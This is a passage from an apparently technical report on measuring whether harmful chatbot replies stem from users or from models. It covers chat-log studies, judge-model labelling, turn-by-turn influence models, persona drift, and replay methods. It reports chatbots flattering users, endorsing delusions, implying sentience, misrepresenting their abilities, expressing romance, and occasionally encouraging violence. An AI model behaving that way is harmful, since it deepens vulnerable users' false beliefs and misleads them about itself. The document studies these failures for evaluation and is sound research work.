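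Chatbots change at least as often as recommenders do, and developers withdraw old versions. Researchers can no longer run YouTube's recommender as it was before 2019, so they will probably never be able to test the original accusation against it directly. An evaluator who suspects a version of a chatbot of causing harm should run the comparison while that version is still available, and keep the exact settings and histories so that others can repeat it.

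## Reading chat logs and the ways they mislead

Investigations of harmful replies usually begin with chat logs. Logs show how people write to an assistant, and a large enough sample shows how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use. But each conversation happened only once, with one model, so an evaluator trying to separate the user's influence from the model's has to compare conversations that differ in many ways.

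### From conversations to rates

Researchers first choose a sample, such as a random week of traffic, conversations that users chose to rate, or logs that people volunteered. This choice determines what the resulting rates describe. The researchers then write a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify. There are usually far too many messages for people to read, so a *judge model* (a language model used to label or score messages) applies the codebook. Human raters independently label a small subset, and the researchers measure how closely the judge's labels match theirs.

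A company that studies its own users has to protect their privacy, so Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without reading them. A model writes a description of each relevant conversation, software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster with illustrative rather than verbatim quotations. The researchers work from counts and these summaries. During development, they noticed that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately, and outsiders cannot check them.

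### A week of conversations with Claude

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. The study therefore excludes one kind of user-driven harm by design. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 conversations on scales from "none" to "severe".

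The scales measure *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
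| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. (Anthropic's chart shows slightly higher figures, including 9.5% for relationships.) Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations but had a rate below 1%.

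Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" on the user's side. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the assistant appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. As each factor became more severe, disempowerment potential mostly became more common, and so did signs that the harm had happened. These signs were rare. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they then regretted.

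The disempowerment scales cover both the user's behaviour and the assistant's, so the amplifying factors can't be treated as the user's contribution and the scales as the model's. The scale for beliefs mainly describes what the assistant does, such as confirming a delusion, although pushback from the user lowers the rating. The scales for value judgements and actions largely describe what the user does, such as repeatedly asking "what should I do". A model whose users ask for more direction could therefore score worse even if its replies were no different. The same judge also rated the factors and the outcomes from the same transcript, which may have made them look more closely related than they are.

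Anthropic nevertheless concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" and that they voluntarily give up their judgement while Claude obliges. The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs into 132 clusters, averaging about 55 conversations each. Claude Opus 4.5 then coded what users did from a description of each cluster, and the researchers weighted the codes by cluster size. The distortion also escalated in most of these conversations, so Claude's earlier replies may partly explain why people kept asking for reassurance, as with the label "frustrated user".

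To study approval and change over time, the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users approved of conversations with disempowerment potential more often than usual, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, but not when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still believed it. Higher user approval does not necessarily carry over into training. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 synthetic prompts, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

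Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the period and rose sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model version. They note that it unfolded over several months rather than in one step at the release, and that the people leaving ratings may have changed.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

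*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families reported it. Many participants came through a support group, and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

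The researchers read through the logs, drafted 53 codes and reduced them to 28 over several rounds of comparing their own labels with those of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Each code applies to either the user's messages or the chatbot's, so "the chatbot endorses a delusion" and "the user endorses a delusion" are separate codes. This makes the codebook more useful for attribution than a single score for the whole conversation. The judge received each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

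| Code | Average share of that party's messages | Flagged messages in the test that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or affirms the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot raises themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
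| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The middle column averages the rates of the 19 participants, so each person counts equally. This matters because one participant's logs contain 31% of all the messages and two participants' logs contain almost half. Romantic replies, for example, average 9.1% across participants, but the total of 45,086 would be about 23% of all chatbot messages if the chatbots wrote half the messages in the logs.

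Some figures in the paper conflict. In their introduction, Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but in a caption they report it in more than 70%, and no table gives a combined rate. They also report romantic messages from all 19 users in one passage and from 15 in another. Their table shows 15 users with at least five such messages, so both could be true.

Their most striking figure about influence also needs care. They write that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do so within the next three messages, but 7.4 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for common events they rise much faster than the probability. The researchers estimate the baseline chance of seeing a code at least once in three messages as 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the code's overall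 rate. Romantic chatbot messages make up 45,086 of the 391,562 messages, so p is 11.5% and the baseline is about 31%. The probability could not have risen 7.4-fold, because it would exceed 100%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability from 31% to about 77%, which is 2.5 times as likely. If the researchers calculated p from chatbot messages alone, the baseline would be higher and the increase smaller.

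Even that increase need not mean that users prompted the romance, because the baseline pools all users. Suppose one user is in a romantic role-play where half of each party's messages are romantic, regardless of what the other has just written, and another user only discusses physics. In the combined log, a romantic message from a user predicts a romantic reply only because it shows which conversation it came from. A baseline from the same conversation would be fairer, but it still wouldn't show who started the romance. A companion study of the same logs examines that question with a model of turn-by-turn influence.

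### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Moore and colleagues tested 560 labels, 20 for each code. They picked half the messages from those the judge had flagged and the other half at random. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of the labels. The judge answered "yes" on 53% of the items and the humans did on 34%. Two raters answering at random at those rates would agree about 49% of the time, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.61 on a version of kappa for several raters, so by this measure the judge did nearly as well as could be expected.

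Most of the judge's errors were false positives, though. It missed only 8 of the 191 labels that the humans accepted, but it wrongly applied 116. On the randomly chosen messages it applied a label 49 times, while the human majority did so 25 times, so the rates in the table could be roughly double what people would have found, and for some codes the gap could be larger. Across all 28 codes, the humans confirmed 68% of the flagged user messages but only 57% of the flagged chatbot messages. Because the errors inflated the chatbot counts more, they probably make the chatbots look somewhat more responsible than they were.

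Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to establish the accuracy of a very rare label. The judge found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly gave this rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a test of this size could easily miss errors that rare.

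For rare and serious labels, people can read every flagged case. Two researchers on Moore and colleagues' team did this for users' suicidal and violent messages. They kept 69 of the 81 messages that the judge had flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had flagged as violent.

They did not check the chatbots' replies to these messages in the same way, and the results for violence are uncertain. In the main text they report that the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of such cases, but in the introduction and a caption they give the figure as a third. The caption also gives 16.7% as the share in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the 17% may be a mistake, but no table shows which figure is right. In the label test, human raters confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that the judge had flagged as encouraging violence, though the judge may be more accurate when the user has just written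 something violent. Only two participants sent more than four violent messages, so either percentage may mostly reflect two people's conversations.

### Other explanations for what the logs show

Role-play is a common source of bad labels. Sharma and colleagues' judge was meant to flag users who treated Claude as a master, but it also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". Moore and colleagues' judge labelled the reply "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship. A judge given only three earlier messages will miss a story the user set up fifty messages ago, and it may label an ironic "clearly I'm the next Einstein" as sincere. Such errors overstate the model's share of the harm when it writes fiction the user requested, and the user's share when the user writes a character's lines. Evaluators can measure the problem by rerunning the judge on a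 sample of whole conversations and counting how many labels change. Some cases will remain unclear even to careful readers, such as that of a participant who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that a character was real.

Even when chats are labelled accurately, comparisons between models can mislead because people choose which assistant to use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT. Users facing trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies, while others noticed that Claude or Gemini criticised ideas that ChatGPT had praised. If people switch models to get the replies they prefer, the more flattering model gains the users who most want flattery, and the raw difference in harm rates overstates the model's effect. Comparing the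 first messages of conversations is a useful check, because users write them before any reply in that conversation can influence them. If one model receives more distressed or grandiose openings, the models have different mixes of users. Similar openings are evidence that the users are alike, but not proof, so later designs assign models at random.

The user mix can also change while the assistant stays the same, which is the main difficulty in explaining the rise in 2025. Part of the increase in Sharma and colleagues' data came from a shift towards personal topics, but they found that rates had also risen within the high-risk topics. Signs of vulnerability had increased too, and people may simply have become more willing to talk about their problems. Attributing the whole rise to the new models would therefore overstate their effect, though holding the user mix fixed could understate it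 if those models attracted more vulnerable users or encouraged people to confide in them. Opening messages also help here, because later replies in the same conversation can't have caused a change in them. The strongest check is to run the same conversation histories through the old and new models.

Trends like these can also produce strong correlations that mean little. In the same data, the monthly share of conversations about mental health correlated with the rate of disempowerment potential in them (r = 0.92), while for software development the correlation was −0.92. This might suggest that users are drawn to disempowering conversations, but Sharma and colleagues caution that other factors could explain it. Rates may simply have been rising in every topic. Topics with a growing share of conversations would then show a positive correlation, and those with a shrinking share, such as software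 development, would show a negative one, whatever users preferred.

Conversations that users rate differ from ordinary ones. The screening model passed 21.6% of a test sample of rated conversations on for closer study, but only 7.35% of ordinary traffic. The samples come from different months, which may explain some of the gap. Which conversations people rate can also change. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and software's share of rated conversations fell. This fits one explanation the researchers propose, which is that better models prompt fewer complaints about basic failures, so emotional conversations make up more of the sample. Ratings probably also exaggerate how much users want to be agreed with, because someone put off by flattery may leave without rating anything. This would shift responsibility towards users. Running the same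 judge on rated and unrated conversations from the same week would show how far the two differ.

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because harm occurred in them, which makes harm look more typical than it is. All of Moore and colleagues' participants reported harm, and all of them wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. If most contented heavy users also write this way, the pattern tells us little about what causes harm. The researchers caution that their codes are not unique to delusional conversations. Noshin and colleagues searched Reddit for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so their estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern describes people already discussing the subject.

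Selecting only harmful cases can even reverse the apparent relationship between user and model. Suppose half of users are vulnerable, half of conversations contain flattery whoever the user is, and harm follows whenever either is present. Among the harmed, flattery appears in half of the vulnerable users' conversations and in all of the others', so the model seems to flatter vulnerable people less. A collection of harmful cases also generally makes the model's behaviour look more dangerous than it is, because it omits everyone who received similar replies and came to no harm. It can't show what the user contributed either, because it omits equally insistent users whom an assistant dissuaded. Researchers can address these problems by adding a comparison group of unharmed people who used the same model over the same period for about as long. Raters should label both groups without knowing who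 was harmed.

A longer conversation gives more opportunities for something to go wrong. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance. Rates per conversation therefore overstate how prone a model is to harmful replies if its users talk for longer. Rates per reply avoid this, but they understate the model's influence if its flattery keeps people talking. Reporting the rate at each turn, along with the share of conversations that get that far, separates these possibilities better than either figure alone.

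Moore and colleagues studied which messages go with longer conversations. They compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and found that the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. At any given relative position, the remaining length is a fixed fraction of the total length, so the result shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. This could be because romance prolongs conversations or because it takes a long time to develop.

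Finally, a log may omit earlier conversations or hidden text that the model received. Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation in isolation, so if a user arrives already convinced of a theory, the belief appears to come from the user even if Claude encouraged it the week before. This overstates the user's share. Moore and colleagues left out hidden entries in ChatGPT's exports, such as system and context messages, which can influence the visible reply. Without these entries, flattery that results from a hidden instruction or stored memory calling for warmth looks like the model's own disposition. Reading each person's conversations in date order is a partial check, since it can show whether the belief or the flattery started in an earlier one. Where developers grant access, researchers could also add the hidden text back and sample new replies to measure its effect.

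ChatGPT's exports also contain replies that the user rejected. The conversation branches each time someone presses "regenerate" or edits an earlier message. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyse, normally the one the user had ended on. If users regenerate until they get a reply they like, that branch makes the model look more agreeable than it usually is and hides the user's part in selecting the reply. The discarded replies answer the same history, so an evaluator can compare them with the kept reply as a small sample of what else the model was likely to write.

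## Measuring who influences whom from turn to turn

A romantic message from a user predicts a romantic reply partly because both belong to a romantic conversation, so the odds ratios that Moore and colleagues report are weak evidence of influence. A fairer test first predicts each speaker's next message from that speaker's own earlier messages. A user who has already made several delusional claims will probably make more, whatever the chatbot writes. If adding the chatbot's earlier messages improves the prediction of the user's next one, the chatbot may have influenced the user.

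### Prediction as evidence of influence

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, gave this idea its standard form. Granger defined one series of measurements, Y, as causing another, X, if the best forecast of X from all available information gets worse when Y's past is left out. Statisticians now call this *Granger causality* to distinguish it from causation in the ordinary sense. If X also helps to predict Y, there is *feedback* between them.

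Nobody has all the available information, so researchers choose a few series. Granger warned that "spurious causality" can arise if they leave out a relevant one, and gave an example in which a hidden series affects Y immediately and X one step later. Y then predicts X without affecting it. Something similar could happen in a chat if a user is reading a mystical book and pastes in passages. The chatbot adopts the book's language in its next reply, and the user, still reading, starts to write that way a few messages later. The chatbot's words then predict the user's because both come from the book.

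A hidden step between cause and effect does not create this problem. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) distinguishes the two cases. If a chatbot's praise excites a user, and the excitement leads to the next delusional message, the praise influenced that message even though the log doesn't record the excitement.

A hidden common cause is an especially likely explanation when each series predicts the other. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a hidden cause can produce one-way prediction only if it affects the predicted series later than the other series. The paper therefore suggests discarding two-way results, even though this misses some real effects. That advice is hard to follow for delusional conversations, because people suspect that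 the user and the model influence each other.

Chat logs have an advantage over economic data because the speakers take turns. Granger noted that one-way influence can look like feedback when measurements are too far apart. A complete log records every message in order, but not what the user read, heard or thought between messages.

In an experiment, researchers could decide at random whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion, so hidden causes such as the user's mood, reading and choice of topic would be unrelated to that decision. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, call such an experiment the gold standard but consider it unethical, so they use the order of messages as the next best evidence.

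### A model with four pathways

Mehta and colleagues analyzed the logs of the 19 people who reported harm, using only the labels for whether a message endorses a delusion. Users endorsed a delusion in 27,677 of their 180,921 messages (15.3%), and chatbots in 59,822 of their 209,526 (28.6%). The statistical model has four pathways of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, chatbot to itself and user to themselves.

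Each pathway has a running total, z, which starts at zero in every conversation. It jumps when the source of the influence endorses a delusion and shrinks by a fixed proportion with each message from the speaker being influenced:

z_t = e^(−λ) × (z_(t−1) + u_t)

Here t counts the influenced speaker's own messages, u_t is the number of new delusional messages from the source, and λ is the decay rate. The *half-life*, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. The totals then affect the *log-odds* (the logarithm of the odds) of the next delusional message. For the user's messages,

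log-odds = α + β_chatbot→user × z_chatbot→user + β_user→user × z_user→user

An equation of the same form models the chatbot's messages. The baseline α and the strengths β can differ from person to person, but each pathway's decay rate is the same for everyone.

One delusional message therefore adds β × e^(−λn) to the log-odds at the influenced speaker's nth message afterwards. The table gives the published averages and the effects calculated from them.

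| Pathway | β (95% interval) | Half-life, in turns | Effect at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 (4.35 to 7.01) | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 (0.88 to 1.61) | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.44) | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.25) | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

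At the first reply, users are about 2.4 times as influential as chatbots. The ratio of their β values is higher, at 4.5, because it leaves out the decay that happens before that reply. For a typical participant with no earlier delusional messages in the conversation, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message endorses one from about 5% to 8%.

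The user's influence on the chatbot also fades faster. The two curves cross where 5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n), which gives n = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have a strong but brief influence on chatbots and that chatbots have a longer-lasting one on people. The chatbot's influence does have a longer half-life, but by the third turn both effects are tiny. The user's influence multiplies the odds by 1.06 and the chatbot's by 1.10. Added up over all turns, the effect of a delusional message on the other party is still larger when the message comes from the user.

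The researchers also calculated how much influence had built up at each point in the real conversations. The chatbots' average influence on users was 0.38 and the users' on chatbots was 0.24, though the intervals overlap. The order reverses mainly because the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often, so their weaker effects added up to more. A statement that chatbots "influence users more" could therefore refer to how often they endorse delusions or to how much each endorsement matters.

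The chatbots' influence on themselves was by far the largest, averaging 1.09. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, it multiplied the odds of another delusional reply by more than seven. Users' influence on themselves had an effect that large in only 2.8% of their messages. After a long run of delusional replies, the average parameters imply about an 80% chance of another, even if the user has endorsed nothing. A single non-delusional reply would lower that only to about 60%. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply as well as whether it avoids one.

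To test for influence on users, they removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and fitted the model again. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference is about 2,988, with 3 degrees of freedom for the pathway's average strength, its variation across people and its decay rate. A value above 7.8 would be significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold isn't exact here, because the decay rate has no meaning once the pathway is removed, but the statistic is so large that no reasonable correction would change the conclusion.

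The statistic is large in large part because there are 180,921 user messages. On average, the fuller model gave each one a probability about 0.8% higher. The chatbot's messages clearly carry some information about what the user will write next, but it is harder to determine where that information comes from.

### What else could link the two speakers

A conversation's topic can affect both speakers, so a chatbot's message can help predict the user's next message without influencing it, even after accounting for the user's earlier messages. Suppose half of someone's conversations are about a cosmic theory and half are about cooking. In the theory conversations, each user message has a 40% chance of endorsing a delusion and each chatbot message has a 60% chance, regardless of what came before. In the cooking conversations, neither speaker endorses a delusion. If the user's first message endorses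 no delusion, the chance that the second one will is 15%. If the chatbot's reply in between endorses a delusion, that chance rises to 40%, but only because the conversation must then be about the theory.

Mehta and colleagues gave each participant a separate baseline, but not each conversation, so differences of this kind can affect the estimate for any of the four pathways. They are especially likely to inflate the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself, since a topic that lasts for many messages looks much like an influence that decays slowly. A separate baseline for each conversation would help, although it wouldn't capture a change of topic halfway through. The test against a one-way model doesn't address the problem, because it rules out only a model in which the user's own past is the sole influence on the user. The researchers didn't fit a model in which a shared topic influences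 both speakers.

Similar results across people are not much reassurance. Mehta and colleagues cautiously report that the chatbot's influence on users varied less from person to person than the users' influence on chatbots, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 2.39. Relative to the averages, though, the chatbot's influence varied slightly more (0.50 against 0.42). Hidden confounders can also produce the same predictive pattern in every setting, as *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) points out. The paper uses the differences that interventions create to tell such patterns apart from real effects.

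A more specific worry is that the label on one speaker's message may depend on what the other speaker said. When the judge model labelled a user's message, it also saw the three earlier messages, which would normally include two from the chatbot. A reply such as "yes, I feel it too" endorses a delusion only if the chatbot has just stated one. Moore and colleagues told the judge to use earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but when a message is short and ambiguous, the other speaker's words decide the label. The estimated influences between speakers mostly disappear within two turns, which is also about as far back as the judge's context went. This could be a coincidence, since real influence may also be brief. Agreement with human raters can't settle the question because the raters saw the same context. Relabelling the messages with the other speaker's words hidden would be a useful check,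 though it would miss some sincere short replies.

Labelling errors may also inflate the estimate of the chatbot's influence. In the small validation test, the judge missed a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. Suppose it misses a delusional message from the user but correctly labels the chatbot's echo of it. If the user then repeats the claim, the statistical model attributes the repetition partly to the chatbot, even though the user made the claim first.

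Other features of the study could make the chatbot's influence look smaller than it is. The running totals reset to zero when a conversation ends, so a belief carried over from an earlier conversation appears to come from the user. The half-life of 0.81 turns describes how long a chatbot's message helps to predict the user's wording. It is weak evidence of how long a belief lasts, since someone can hold a delusion for months without repeating it in every message. Mehta and colleagues also did not model corrections, so a reply that challenged the delusion counts the same as one on an unrelated topic.

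The sample limits the result, and a better model could not fix this. Everyone in it had a delusional episode, and Mehta and colleagues accept that their findings depend on this. How widely the estimates apply also depends more on the number of people than on the number of messages. Two participants supplied almost half of the messages, so the likelihood test in particular may depend heavily on a few people.

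The study is good evidence that users' own earlier messages are not the only predictor of what they write next. Its results are consistent with chatbots and users drawing each other further into delusions, which seems likely to have happened in at least some of these conversations. But the estimates probably combine real influence with shared topics and linked labels in unknown proportions, so it would be a mistake to turn them into percentages of responsibility.

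### Whether a model's influence on itself is disposition

When a chatbot writes a reply, any flattery in its earlier replies is already part of the conversation history. How strongly the model reacts to that flattery is part of its policy, and so of its disposition. The chatbot-to-itself pathway combines this history with the model's reaction to it. In that pathway, z describes what the model has already written, and β and λ would describe how it reacts to its own words if the estimates were free of confounding.

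Where the comparison starts determines which of these an evaluator should attribute to the model. To find out whether another model would have answered message 60 better, the evaluator should take the first 59 messages as given. To find out whether the user would have reached that point with another model, the evaluator should count the earlier replies as part of the model's effect, because another model would have written different ones. In the invented case of the theory of primes and gravity, suppose an assistant is cautious when the theory first comes up but continues any flattery already in the transcript. It would do badly in the first comparison and might do well in the second.

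The earlier replies may come from a different model. For one participant in Moore and colleagues' data, the most-used model accounted for only 67% of the messages whose model is known. If that person switched models during a conversation, some of what looks like a model influencing itself is one model continuing another's text.

Evaluators can also study what influences the chatbot through experiments, without the ethical objection to experimenting on people. For example, they can measure its influence on itself directly by rewriting one of its earlier endorsements as a correction and sampling new replies. Time-order evidence from logs is therefore most valuable for measuring the chatbot's influence on people.

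### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged each model's activations over its replies in character, and separately over its replies as an ordinary assistant. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the first average to the second. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual persona, and a move away from the assistant end is called *persona drift*.

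To find out when models drift from their usual assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to that persona when helping with coding and writing. They drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, regardless of which of three models played the user. Drift was associated with messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded accounts of its inner experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept the model close to its usual persona.

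The researchers then represented each user message as a list of numbers capturing its meaning, and used those numbers to predict the position of the reply. The latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends most on the latest message and less on its previous position.

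These figures don't rule out the flywheel, because they don't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation. A message about AI consciousness shows which kind of conversation it belongs to, and may be a response to what the model wrote earlier, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The 10% figure is also consistent with each position depending entirely on the latest message. If that were so, and neighbouring positions had a correlation of 0.8, the message would explain (1 − 0.8) ÷ 2, or 10%, of the change. A stronger test would predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position.

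The results may still help to explain those of Mehta and colleagues, who reduced each user message to a yes-or-no label. "Tell me more about your awakening" might be labeled "no" even though it strongly encourages the chatbot to stay on the subject. The statistical model would then attribute the chatbot's next delusional reply to its earlier ones. This is another reason to suspect that the chatbot influences itself less than estimated. However, the two studies used different models, and simulated users may not write like people in a delusional episode.

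Drift only partly predicts harm. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a character to play and then asked a harmful question, the model's distance from the assistant end correlated only moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

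The researchers also limited how far the activations could move from the assistant end. This cut harmful replies to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. In one test conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. The model, Qwen 3 32B, called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, the model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. Since the user's messages hadn't changed, the difference came from the model. However, this is a single chosen example, and the later user messages were responses to replies that the limited model never gave.

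In another of their conversations, a prompt set Qwen up as a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. Ordinary how-to questions then moved it back towards the assistant end. When it was next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the samples. Its earlier harmful replies were still in the history, so at least in this case they were not enough to keep the behaviour going after the user changed the subject.

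*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) put 23 models into the same long coding session, asked each one questions about itself and its preferences, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. Seventeen became less like a standard assistant by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift tended to appear early instead of growing steadily. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so it did not depend on the details of one history. Among models tested throughout the session, the average shift ranged from 0.83 points away from the assistant style to 0.15 towards it. The behaviour was mostly harmless, such as naming a favourite programming language, but the spread shows that a model's susceptibility to its history is part of its disposition.

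## Replaying real conversations with the model changed

Ding and colleagues gave many models the same history of a coding session. This method also works for conversations in which something went wrong. In a *replay*, an evaluator gives a model the recorded history of a real conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and has it write the next reply. Every model answers the same messages, so differences between their replies cannot come from the user.

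### The procedure

1. Choose the histories by a rule set in advance. If the aim is to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, the rule must ignore how the original model replied.
2. Cut each transcript just after a user message. Keep everything before the cut, including any system prompt and stored memory that the evaluator can recover.
3. Have every model write the next reply, including the original model, and draw several replies from each.
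4. Give all the replies to the same judge without revealing which model wrote them.
5. Compare the models' rates on the same histories. Calculate the uncertainty by treating people, not messages, as the independent units.

*Resampling* means drawing many replies from one model at the same history. The *elicitation probability* is the share of those replies that show the behaviour in question. In a dispute over a single harmful reply, this probability shows whether the reply was typical. If the original model replies in a similar way in 95 of 100 draws, the reply was to be expected, whereas 2 of 100 would mean it was unusual. Even 0 of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. For an average over many conversations, extra histories usually improve the estimate more than extra draws, because repeated draws don't reduce the error from having few conversations.

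### Discarding the new reply or continuing from it

After scoring the new reply, the evaluator can discard it and go back to the recorded transcript for the next test, so that each test concerns one reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, write X → Y for model X continuing histories recorded with model Y. If r is the rate of harmful replies and the test reproduces the product perfectly, the difference between the two models in real use is

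r(X → X) − r(Y → Y) = [r(X → Y) − r(Y → Y)] + [r(X → X) − r(X → Y)]

The first bracket is the model's effect on the next reply with the conversation histories held fixed, which is what replay with discarding estimates. The second bracket is the effect of the different histories that people have when they use X. These histories differ partly because X's earlier replies change what users say next and partly because X may attract different users.

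In the invented case of the theory of primes and gravity, discarding the new replies can show whether another assistant would have offered to draft the resignation letter. To find out whether the user would have decided to resign at all, the evaluator has to start the replay early and keep the new replies in the conversation.

The simplest way to continue the conversation is to send the recorded user messages in order, whatever the model replies. This estimates how a model's replies build on one another for a user who would have written the same messages regardless. With a real transcript, the recorded messages soon stop fitting the new replies. For example, "yes, draft it" makes no sense after a reply that advises against resigning.

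Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, used a written script instead of a real transcript. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, which portray a man sliding from odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated the situation as a possible mental health problem on day 3 of the script, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view by day 21 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Tests of single replies would miss much of this timing. However, each model had only one conversation, so some of the differences may be chance, and the man's messages could not change in response to the replies. Simulated users can react to what a model says, but they introduce other problems.

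### DelusionEval

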